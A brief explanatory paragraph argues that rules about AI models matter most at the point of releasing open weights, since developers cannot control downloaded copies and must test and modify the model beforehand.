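Rules about models matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights. After that, better management at the company can't change what other people build with the copies they have downloaded, so the developer has to test the model and make any changes to the weights before releasing them.
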